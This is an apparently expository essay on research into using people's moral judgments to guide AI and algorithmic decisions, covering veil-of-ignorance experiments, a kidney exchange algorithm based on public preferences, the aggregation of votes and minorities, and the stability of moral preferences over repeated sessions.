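The social dilemma of self-driving cars disappears behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose a person knows only that she is equally likely to be any of ten people, nine pedestrians and one passenger. Her chance of dying is 1 in 10 if the car sacrifices its passenger and 9 in 10 if it does not. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) gave some of their 735 participants these odds and asked what they would want the car to do. Others considered a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. Both groups then judged the ordinary version of the case, and those who had imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten were more likely to approve of a car that saved the nine.

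Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, used the veil to have people choose a general principle instead of judging a case. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 people for a game about harvesting trees. Each participant believed the other three players in the group were people, but they were computer programs. The four players' fields had different numbers of trees. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and the participant chose whether it should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players who already had good fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs before they chose, and others learned it only afterwards.

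People behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often in four of the five studies. In the second study, which had 776 participants after exclusions, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. With that odds ratio, if half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst off, about 72 percent of the people who didn't know their field would do so.

The researchers then assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some participants had chosen to help the worst off, had benefited from it, and would now do better under the other principle. In the second study, 66 percent of such people kept to their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. This is what one would expect if many in the latter group had chosen the principle because it benefited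 them. The veil did not have the same effect on people who had chosen the largest total harvest and would now lose by it, as 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the others kept to their choice. The extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to the same principle.

People might choose to help the worst off only because they fear ending up with the worst field. To check this, Weidinger and colleagues measured participants' attitudes to risk and asked them to explain their choices. In the first study, whether a person mentioned fairness or equality accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 percent. The comparison somewhat favours fairness, because people explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just helped the worst off will naturally call this fair. Neither account easily explains why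 the veil still increased support for the worst off when participants knew that the other players were bots, which could not benefit from fair treatment.

The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". Participants still saw charts of how each would distribute the harvest, but the veil had no significant effect on their choices. With only 235 participants, the study may have missed a real effect. Still, it suggests that people's response to a principle depends partly on the words used to describe it.

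### A ventilator for the younger or the older patient

Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the veil of ignorance to age at a peak of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans feared that hospitals would run out of ventilators. In their dilemma, a doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and staff are already preparing him for it, but a 25-year-old arrives moments later. The ventilator would work equally well for either, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Participants read that some ethicists prefer "first come, first served" because it ignores age, while another principle is to save the most years of life. They then said whether it was morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

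Before this question, a randomly chosen group did a veil exercise. They imagined having an equal chance of being either patient and stated what they would want for purely selfish reasons. A person in that position would die at 25 or 80 if the older patient got the ventilator, an average of 52.5, and at 65 or 80 if the younger patient got it, an average of 72.5. About three-quarters wanted the doctor to save the younger patient.

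The table shows how many people in the larger of the two studies then judged it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

| Respondent's age | Without the veil exercise | After the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 64.7% | 63.4% |
| 31–59 | 47.5% | 59.9% |
| 60 and over | 32.9% | 55.4% |

These figures include all 1,778 participants. The researchers' main analysis left out people who had misunderstood a dilemma, and the change among the oldest group was even larger there, from 33 to 62 percent. But this excluded about 45 percent of the people who had done the veil exercise and only 13 percent of the others, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The full sample is safer, but its oldest group contains only 156 people, so the size of the change is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

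The youngest and oldest groups differed by 32 percentage points without the exercise and by only 8 with it. Many older respondents therefore seem to have opposed favouring the young because of their own position. Younger respondents' answers hardly changed. The experiment cannot show whether they were already impartial or were following self-interest, because the veil and self-interest both lead a 25-year-old to favour the younger patient.

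The Moral Machine found no such split by age. But most users who gave their age were young, so even the older half probably included few people over 60. A survey with more pensioners might have found a weaker preference for sparing the young, particularly if it had reminded them of their own stake.

People who had just said that they would want the younger patient saved might also have approved of saving him because they wanted to seem consistent. Huang and her colleagues controlled for similar influences in their 2019 experiments, but not in the ventilator studies. The question is also a weak test of support for age-based priority, because someone equally content with a coin toss could truthfully answer that giving the ventilator to the younger patient is acceptable. The 61 percent of all veil participants who gave that answer may therefore not all have thought that the doctor should save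 him.

Even so, the result challenges the view that impartiality rules out attention to age. Rawls designed the veil to make people choose impartially, and most people who used it accepted a decision that favours the young. They may have given both patients equal consideration and still found it acceptable to favour the younger one.

The veil of ignorance can't settle whether the younger patient's claim is stronger, because people behind it would still have to decide what to compare. Huang and colleagues gave participants equal odds of being either patient, which encourages them to compare average lifespans, as Harsanyi would. Rawls would compare the worst outcomes. If what matters is the age at which someone dies, the worst outcome is death at 25 if the older patient gets the ventilator and death at 65 if the younger one does, so the younger patient should get it. This is close to the fair-innings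 argument. But if what matters is the life a patient still has ahead, the patient without the ventilator has none in either case, so neither rule is better.

The philosopher Norman Daniels suggested a different veil for health care, one that hides only a person's age. Behind it, she plans as if she will live through every stage of life under the rules she chooses. Her younger and older selves don't compete as two patients do, because she can reach 65 only if she survives 25. This supports the lifetime argument for age-based priority but does not answer the objection about people who are already old.

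Weidinger and colleagues prefer to ask people for principles because the public can read and debate a one-sentence principle, whereas a large set of verdicts can contain conflicts and biases that nobody has examined. But a principle can be so general that people who accept it disagree about what it requires. "Help the worst off" was clear in the harvesting game, where the worst off had the fewest trees. In the hospital, the worst off could be the patient who has had the shorter life, or the principle might not settle the choice because both patients will die without the ventilator.

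People choosing a principle therefore need to see some of the cases it would decide and to have more than two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues suggest adding options such as giving everyone equal benefits. For the ventilator, one could add a lottery between the two patients, which favours neither the younger one nor whoever reached the hospital first.

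## A kidney exchange that follows public choices

In the ventilator dilemma, a doctor decides which patient to save, but for some kidney transplants an algorithm has a large part in the decision. Exchanges in the US, the UK and the Netherlands use algorithms to match patients with living donors, and somebody has to choose what these algorithms take into account. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues designed a procedure for basing that choice on the public's moral judgments. They carried out the whole procedure, from surveying people to testing a working algorithm on simulated patients.

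### How a kidney exchange works

A healthy person can live with one kidney, so a relative may offer to donate one to a patient whose kidneys have failed. But the relative's kidney may be incompatible with the patient, often because of blood type. A kidney exchange lets patients in this position trade donors.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |
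| 3 | B | A |

A patient with type A blood cannot take a type B kidney, and a type B patient cannot take a type A kidney, so none of these donors can help their own patient. Pair 2 can trade with either pair 1 or pair 3, because in both cases each donor suits the other pair's patient. It cannot trade with both, because its donor has only one kidney to give. Either way, two patients will receive kidneys and one type B patient will go without.

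A standard algorithm maximises the number of transplants, so it treats these two trades as tied, and details of the software determine which one it picks. If the patient in pair 1 is 30 and the patient in pair 3 is 70, priority for younger patients favours the first trade, while impartiality gives no reason to prefer either.

Real exchanges are larger, and a trade can form a ring of three or four pairs. Surgeons perform all the operations in a ring at the same time, so no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. With many pairs, there are too many possible combinations for a person to search. Most exchanges also give some matches extra weight. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set these weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. The US exchange, for example, considered which hospital had registered a pair and whether the patient had ever donated an organ.

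### Which features should count

Freedman and colleagues let members of the public suggest features, whereas the designers of the Moral Machine chose its characters' features themselves. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine that a country was writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four features that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped features that the US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility.

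Age came up 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions in favour and 5 against, and general health problems unrelated to the kidneys had 44 in favour and 9 against. Mentions in favour then dropped to 18 for having dependants, 9 for criminal record and 7 for contribution to society. The researchers kept the top three categories.

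The figure for age is probably too high, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge, because the instructions gave age as an example of a feature the policy might consider. They chose age because people often named it in informal trials and because US policy already gave it some weight. Answers to an open-ended question depend on what comes to mind as well as what people believe. As the researchers point out, perhaps 30 participants would have agreed that criminal record should count if someone had asked them directly. By the same reasoning, more than 10 might have objected to age. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents did object to using age when asked directly about cars, though people may think age is more relevant to a transplant, where it can suggest how long the patient will benefit.

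Despite this flaw, asking about features first was an improvement. Moral Machine users favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, then mostly rejected that preference when they set the sliders. Freedman and colleagues tried to remove features that people would reject before anyone chose between patients. For example, most participants did not accept race as a criterion, so no patient description mentioned it and the algorithm could not learn to use it directly. The algorithm could still learn a hidden bias if an accepted feature, such as drinking, was more common in one group than another.

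### Choosing between eight patients

For the second survey, Freedman and colleagues gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had consumed either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. These values combine into eight profiles, which make 28 pairs. Another 289 people from Mechanical Turk saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. The table shows how often they chose each patient.

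| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94.0% |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 63.2% |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56.1% |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 23.6% |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% |

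Each percentage is an average over seven different opponents, so the 94.0 percent does not mean that 94 percent of people preferred a 30-year-old to an otherwise identical 70-year-old. But the effect of age can be worked out from the table. The four young profiles won 69.4 percent of their comparisons on average. Each of them faced three other young profiles, and in those comparisons a young patient won and a young patient lost, so the average there must be one half. Each also faced four old profiles. If p is the share of young-against-old comparisons that the young patient won, then

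(3 × 0.5 + 4p) / 7 = 0.694, so p ≈ 0.84.

The same calculation gives 78 percent for the lighter drinker and 66 percent for the patient without cancer. Age therefore had the largest effect. Its effect was also larger than in the Moral Machine, where users spared the young about 74.5 percent of the time.

But participants ranked a 70-year-old whose only drawback was age above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Someone who relied only on the fair-innings argument would have ranked all four young patients at the top. The results also cannot show why drinking mattered so much. Participants may have thought that heavy drinkers were partly responsible for their illness, or expected a drinker's new kidney to fail sooner.

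The survey also had the Moral Machine's main weakness, since participants could not answer that two patients had an equal claim. In four of the 28 pairs, the patients differed only in age, so a person who thought age irrelevant had no basis for choosing. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) tested what such people do by putting 15 kidney questions to 62 people who could answer "flip a coin" and to 60 who had to choose a patient. The results ruled out the assumption that undecided people pick at random when they have to choose.

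This matters because a forced vote can then produce the wrong winner. In an example from *Indecision Modeling*, patient X beats patient Y by 10 votes to 6. When the voters may also say that they are undecided, X gets 4 votes and Y gets 5, with 7 undecided. X won the first vote only because most of the undecided people leaned the same way. (*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) later offered the coin flip to language models.)

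Participants took seven minutes on average to complete the kidney survey, or at most 15 seconds per pair. They saw each pair only once, so nobody could tell whether they would give the same answer a second time.

### From choices to scores

To turn the choices into numbers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, with one set of scores for all participants together. The chance that a randomly chosen participant prefers patient i, with score pᵢ, to patient j, with score pⱼ, is

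P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The researchers illustrate the model with three patients, a, b and c. For each pair, 100 people choose who should get the kidney. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can set a's score to 1. The first result would then give b a score of 37/63, or about 0.59, and the second would give c 28/72, or about 0.39. But with these scores, the model predicts that b beats c about 60 times, and the actual count was 58. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, because only two scores are left to adjust. The best fit is 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which predicts 64, 71 and 59 wins.

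The misfit in this example is tiny, but the model can hide a serious one. If 60 percent of people preferred patient a to b, 60 percent preferred b to c, and 60 percent preferred c to a, the model would give all three patients the same score, as if people had no preferences among them.

Freedman and colleagues fitted the model to their 8,092 real choices in two ways. In the first, they gave each of the eight profiles its own score. The top profile scored 1, the young light drinker with past cancer scored 0.24, the young heavy drinker without cancer scored 0.10, and the bottom profile scored 0.003. In the second, they built the scores from the three features, so that each drawback reduced a patient's score by a fixed proportion.

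The two published sets of scores differ on whether drinking or cancer counts more heavily against a patient, almost certainly because of a printing error. The second set gives the young heavy drinker 0.29 and the young patient with a past cancer 0.13, which reverses their order. If each drawback multiplies the score by a fixed amount, a young patient with both should score 0.29 × 0.13, or about 0.038. The published table lists 0.089 for that patient and 0.038 for the 70-year-old with no other drawback. All the multiplications work if the second column is in order of the profiles' identification numbers, while the rows are in order of preference. When the column is rearranged to match the rows, both methods rank the eight profiles identically, and drinking counts more than cancer in both.

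The scores measure how widely people agree about which patient to save, not how strongly they feel. As Freedman and colleagues warn, the top profile's score of 1 and the next one's 0.24 do not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. If everyone thought that one patient had a very slightly better claim than another, the first would win every comparison, and the ratio between their scores would have no upper limit.

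### Breaking ties

Participants had only compared one patient with another, so they had never said whether they would rather save two people from the top profile or three from a lower one. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it would be wrong to let the scores reduce the number of transplants, and used the scores only to break ties.

The algorithm runs twice. The first run ignores the patients' personal features and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, Q. The second run considers only combinations that help Q patients and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. In the example with three pairs, Q is 2, so the algorithm compares the two trades and chooses the one that includes the 30-year-old. If another combination could help three patients, the algorithm would choose it over any combination that helps two, even if the three had low scores.

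This order of priorities combines two principles that conflict in many of the other cases. The algorithm first maximises the number of patients it helps, counting every life the same, and uses age only to break ties. Many people who would object to letting three old patients die to save two young ones might accept this. Someone who believes in impartiality would still object, because a coin toss could break the ties without favouring anyone. German law forbids driverless cars to use age even in this limited way.

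Freedman and colleagues compared their algorithm with the standard one in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Pairs joined and left the pool, and half of the proposed matches were set to fail, because real ones often fall through for medical or practical reasons. Each algorithm matched about 61.7 percent of pairs overall. The totals could have differed, because who receives a kidney on one day affects which matches are possible later.

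The standard algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients, whatever their profile, while the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. A rule that only breaks ties can have a large effect because ties are common and a patient who loses a tie one day may lose another the next.

Almost all of this effect fell on pairs who were already hard to match. A patient with type O blood can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB blood can give only to a type AB patient. When a pair included such a patient or donor, its chances of a match rose or fell substantially with the patient's score. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms. So the public's scores would substantially lower a 70-year-old heavy drinker's chances only if her blood type or her donor's already made a match difficult. Freedman and colleagues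 did not say whether this counts for or against using the scores.

The sizes of the scores mattered very little in the simulations. Freedman and colleagues also tried a set of scores that kept the same order but fell in equal steps, from 1 to 0.999 and so on down to 0.993, and it matched almost the same proportions of each profile as the original set. In principle the sizes could change a choice, because the algorithm adds the scores up. Suppose it must choose between helping one patient from the top profile and one from the bottom, or two from the second-ranked profile. The first option wins under the original scores, by 1.003 to about 0.47, but loses under the equal-step scores, by 1.993 to 1.998.

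Because the algorithm depends almost entirely on the order of the scores, the ratios between them do not have to be meaningful. This largely answers a criticism that Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) made in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They objected that the kidney study treated the chance of being preferred as a measure of benefit to society. They correctly noted that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, this does not make the young patient worth nine times as much.

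Relying on the order creates a different problem, because it ignores the size of the majority. According to the fitted scores, people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker about 60 percent of the time if neither had had cancer. When breaking a tie between these two patients, the algorithm always chooses the younger one, as a simple majority vote would.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. The participants may not represent the public, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. A real policy would need to consider more than two ages and would have to involve patients, donors and surgeons. The study shows that the technical part is feasible, so the difficult questions are whose judgments to use and how to combine them.

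### Letting modelled voters decide

Noothigattu and colleagues used voting to answer the second of these questions. They argued that philosophers have not agreed on ethical principles to give a self-driving car, but that the car could follow society's opinion instead. Their system builds a statistical model of each voter, uses it to predict how that person would vote on dilemmas they have never seen, and combines the predicted votes to reach a decision.

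They used about 18 million decisions by 1.3 million Moral Machine users. For each user they estimated 23 weights. Twenty were for the game's characters, and the others were for the total number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The score of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the user's weight for it. The larger the gap between two outcomes' scores, the more likely the user is to choose the higher-scoring one.

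A car could not consult more than a million models in the second before a crash. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore averaged all the users' weights in advance. The car would choose the outcome with the highest average score. They proved that if the averaged model describes the voters' preferences, this outcome wins or ties for first place under nearly all common voting rules, so nobody has to decide which rule is fairest.

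To measure how much averaging distorted the result, the researchers compared it with elections among randomly sampled models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two methods chose the same outcome 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten, so averaging rarely changed the outcome. But this test doesn't measure how well the models match the people. Users had made only about 14 decisions each, too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. When the researchers simulated voters with just 10 weights, models based on 30 decisions picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, and models based on 100 decisions did so 92.4 percent of the time.

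Noothigattu and colleagues expected many of these errors, and those of users who answered carelessly, to cancel out across a million people. Random errors do cancel, but a bias that users share, such as the preference for high-status characters, would remain in the average weights. Freedman and colleagues' first survey guards against this problem, but the voting system has no equivalent step. Its designers admitted that it was questionable to decide who lives based on gender and profession. They hoped to add legal and ethical principles later and use the vote only for cases that those principles leave open. Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics would leave much less for the vote to decide.

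### Minorities and people who want a coin toss

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) asked how a minority would fare if a machine followed average weights. They studied the simplest case, a population of two groups where, within each group, everyone agrees.

Suppose three-quarters of voters care only about giving kidneys to younger patients, and one quarter care only about how long a patient has waited. The average rule gives youth a weight of 0.75 and waiting time a weight of 0.25. The groups disagree whenever one patient is younger and the other has waited longer. In those cases, the patient who has waited longer gets the kidney only if the difference in waiting time is more than three times the difference in age, with both measured on comparable scales.

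Feffer and colleagues calculate how often this happens by treating the differences between two options as a direction on a graph and assuming that every direction is equally likely. These two groups disagree over a 90-degree range of directions on each side of the graph. The minority wins when waiting time dominates, which covers arctan(1/3), or about 18 degrees, of each range. It therefore wins about 20 percent of the disputes, although it has 25 percent of the votes.

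The shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart. If the minority instead favored older patients as strongly as the majority favored younger ones, the average weight on youth would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the younger patient would get the kidney every time.

A majority vote on each pair of patients would be even harsher on the smaller group than averaging, because that group would lose every dispute. Feffer and colleagues' result is a problem mainly for anyone who expects averaging to give each group a say in proportion to its size.

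The minority does worse if voters are strategic. In the example, the majority could pretend to count waiting time against a patient, giving it a weight of −1/3. The average weight on waiting time would then be 0.75 × (−1/3) + 0.25 = 0, and only youth would affect the machine's decisions. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence if it knows how the minority will vote. Sometimes each side keeps wanting to change its vote in response to the other, but whenever neither does, the majority wins every dispute. People voting on a real policy would have reason to exaggerate, whereas users of the Moral Machine had little, because their answers would not control any real cars.

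Averaging can also override people who believe in impartiality, even when they are the majority. Suppose that 90 of 100 voters think age is irrelevant and give it a weight of zero, while the other 10 favour the young and give youth a weight of 1. The zeros reduce the average weight to 0.1 but cannot bring it to zero, so when two patients differ only in age, the younger one always gets the kidney. Freedman and colleagues' method would do the same. If the 90 tossed coins in the survey, the younger patient would win about 55 comparisons out of 100, receive the higher score and win every such tie.

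Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways to combine votes. One takes the median weight for each feature, so no individual has a reason to lie. In their two-group case, however, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The median would still protect the 90 impartial voters, since the median weight on age would be zero. The other method, random dictatorship, picks one voter at random and follows that person's preferences. This gives each group influence in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have usually found it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and only one person's preferences count.

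That objection is strong when a society makes one major decision, but weaker for a kidney exchange, which breaks ties repeatedly and could pick a new voter each time. A follow-up study, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), also moved away from a single set of scores, representing the public by a range of differing preferences instead. The resulting matches ranked higher on average in individual people's own orderings, and no fewer patients received kidneys.

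If the exchange picked a new voter for each tie, it would toss a coin in 90 percent of the ties between patients who differ only in age and choose the younger patient in the other 10 percent. The younger patient would then win 55 percent of the time instead of always. But this would work only if the survey had let the 90 impartial voters ask for a coin toss instead of making them choose a patient.

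## Asking the same people the same dilemma ten times

Anyone who builds a rule from survey answers assumes that people would answer the same way on another day. Neither the kidney exchange study nor the Moral Machine could test this, because participants rarely saw the same dilemma twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested it by asking people the same kidney questions repeatedly over two weeks.

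### Ten sessions in two weeks

The researchers ran two online studies with up to ten sessions each. They recruited 30 people for the first and 82 for the second, and analysed the answers of those who completed at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. Each session had 60 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. To make these six hard to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their features. Neither study gave the patients' ages, so the results are relevant to age-based priority only through the years of life each patient stood to gain.

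Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked about the same dilemma again. Boerstler and colleagues measured it as the percentage of a person's answers that favored the patient she chose more often. If she chose the same patient 8 times out of 10, her stability was 80 percent. The lowest possible score is 50 percent, but someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 62 percent over ten repeats, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

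Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and had two dependants, while the second would gain 5 years and had none. Nearly everyone chose the same patient in the easy pairs, and average stability was about 99 percent. The other three were meant to divide people, like this pair from the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
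| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A received 52.9 percent of the choices, and average stability was 86.4 percent. The other two hard pairs in the second study averaged 85.8 and 87.9 percent. In the first study only one pair really divided people, and its average stability was 89.7 percent. Boerstler and colleagues say that people changed their answers in controversial cases about 10 to 18 percent of the time, though the averages for these four pairs imply 10 to 14 percent. Individuals varied widely. Some split their answers to a hard pair evenly, and only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

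People also change their verdicts on dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. In an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 8 to 20 percent of participants did so on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

### What one session can teach an algorithm

Suppose that 53 of 100 people usually prefer patient A and 47 usually prefer patient B, and that each of them departs from their usual answer 14 percent of the time. On any one day, patient A can expect

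53 × 0.86 + 47 × 0.14 ≈ 52 votes.

But the total will vary from day to day, and patient B would win outright on about 22 days in 100. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm always breaks a tie in favour of the higher-scoring patients, so it could turn a chance result from one day's vote into a fixed rule. A larger survey would reduce this risk, and a clear majority would almost remove it, since random changes pull a majority towards half but rarely reverse it.

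Averaging over a crowd doesn't help someone who wants a model of one person, such as a tool that advises a doctor according to her own values. To see how much such a model would depend on the day, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 percent of the pairs, compared with about 74 percent for models of two different people, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

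This comparison makes people look more changeable than they are. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions still agreed only about 88 percent of the time, because one session has too few answers to identify the rule precisely. To compare different people, they fitted each person's model to all of that person's sessions, which made these models more precise than the single-session ones. With equal amounts of data, the gap between people's agreement with themselves and with strangers would probably be wider.

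A designer cannot avoid the problem by asking only easy questions. Almost any way of weighing years of life against waiting time would favour the first patient in the easy pair, so a designer learns little from the answer about how a person weighs the two. Hard pairs would show this, but those are the pairs people waver on.

### Why people change their answers

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair in the table, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

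The number of differences between the patients also didn't explain much. In one easy pair, the patients differed in all five features, as they did in the hard pairs, yet stability was 99 percent. How closely the participant valued the two patients was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, the scoring method from the kidney exchange study, to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature, then added up the weights for each patient. People changed their answers more often when the two totals were closer.

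Part of this link may come from the method, because the researchers included the repeated pairs when they estimated the weights. Someone who wavers between two patients will automatically get weights that give those patients similar scores. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) estimated the weights from the other pairs only, and the link remained. Their study was also much larger, with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time. People whose choices drew on more features changed their answers more often.

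The larger sample also let the researchers look for different kinds of change. As a group, the 196 participants with the steadiest answers relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Another 55 gave inconsistent answers to the repeated pairs, but the weights behind their choices stayed fairly constant. The remaining 153 gave unsteady answers, and their weights seemed to shift from session to session. That shift may be partly an illusion, since a model fitted to 60 erratic answers will produce different weights each time even if the person's values stay the same. Models built for each of these 153 people had error rates about 16 percentage points higher than models of the steadiest participants, and the errors tended to increase over time.

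Suppose a participant considers five features in the first session and only two in the last. Her early answers are the better guide to her values if she was tired by the end, but her later answers are better if she had worked out what she cares about. Her choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend that researchers also ask people for their reasons.

### How people explain their choices

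In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) had already done this in interviews with 20 Americans. Each participant discussed which features should matter and then chose between patients in three pairs. One pair was a version of the hard pair in the table above, without the detail that the dependant was elderly. Twelve participants chose patient A in that pair, and eight chose patient B.

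One participant found the choice very difficult and settled on patient B because of the extra years of life. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose patient A for the longer wait. A third also chose patient A, because ten more years might let a child grow up before losing a parent, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would have recorded the last two answers as the same preference.

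Many participants simplified the problem before deciding. They ignored small differences, counted the points in each patient's favour, or relied on one decisive feature. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Models that give a fixed amount of credit for each dependant cannot represent this, because only the first dependant mattered to these participants.

Almost everyone mentioned age without prompting, usually because a younger patient would have longer to live or would recover better from surgery. Five people worried about discrimination, and two of them suggested giving lower priority only to patients much older than the others. If these two had to choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, a survey would probably count them as supporters of age-based priority, even though they might think a 30-year-old and a 45-year-old have an equal claim.

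Four of the 20 changed an opinion as they explained it. One had said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. This suggests that a person's answers may also vary because she fills in the missing details differently on different days, even if her principles stay the same.

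People in interviews may invent reasons for choices they made by instinct. One way to check their reasons is to see whether they predict other choices. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built models that decide in two steps, as many of the interviewed people said they did. The model first edits each feature of the patients, for example by ignoring it, reducing it to "none" or "some", or giving less credit for each additional year. It then compares the patients on the edited features. How it edits one feature can depend on another, so dependants might count only if the patient is young. These models predicted people's kidney choices at least as well as earlier models. Simple shortcuts can therefore account for the choices, although two people can reason differently and still choose the same patients.

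### People who would rather not choose

Some answers may be unstable because the person has no preference to report. In the coin-flip experiment from *Indecision Modeling*, participants who could flip a coin did so in 29.6 percent of their answers and chose the more popular patient in 62.5 percent. Participants who had to choose picked that patient 83.4 percent of the time. If the two groups held similar views, undecided people who had to choose would have picked the more popular patient well over half the time:

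(83.4 − 62.5) / 29.6 ≈ 0.71

A larger study looked for the reasons behind indecision. Its 132 participants each judged 40 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and 106 of them chose to flip a coin at least once. The researchers tested whether people did this because the patients seemed nearly equal, because both had strong claims, because both had weak claims, or because each was better in some respect. No single explanation fitted everyone. Near-equality best explained the answers of 29 people, and strong claims on both sides best explained those of 22. For another 30, a neural network predicted the answers best, so their reasons remain unknown.

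Repeating a question will not always expose indecision. The researchers describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin toss when they could have one. Asked ten times without that option, they would probably choose the lighter drinker every time and score 100 percent for stability. A stable answer, including one that favours the young, may therefore reflect only a consistent way of breaking ties.

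An unstable answer can be just as misleading. If a person believes all lives matter equally and tosses a coin whenever two patients differ only in age, her answer will keep changing even though her principle stays the same.

### Principles about a whole rule

Sometimes a person has a definite principle that no single choice can express. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish principles that apply to each case separately from principles that apply to a rule as a whole, where a rule settles what happens in every possible case. "Save the larger group" is the first kind, because anyone can apply it to one crash without knowing about any others. Proportionality, which requires each group to receive a certain share of the benefits, is the second kind. Equal treatment is too. It requires the same outcome in two cases that differ only in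 a trait such as sex, so one outcome by itself can neither satisfy nor violate it.

To see what goes wrong, suppose a respondent wants self-driving cars to spare men and women equally often, but also has a slight wish to spare women. She gives equality a weight of 0.9 and sparing women a weight of 0.1. There are only two kinds of crash, which happen equally often, and in each the car must hit either one man or one woman. The table scores the four possible rules on each principle, from 0 for not satisfied to 1 for fully satisfied.

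| Spared in crash 1 | Spared in crash 2 | Equality (weight 0.9) | Sparing women (weight 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Woman | Man | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Man | Woman | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Man | Man | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now a survey asks her about crash 1 alone. Equality favours sparing the woman here if cars will spare the man in crash 2, and sparing the man here if they will spare the woman in crash 2. She doesn't know which they will do, and the two possibilities give her equally strong reasons for opposite choices. So she follows her slight wish to spare women and answers "the woman", and she gives the same answer about crash 2 for the same reason.

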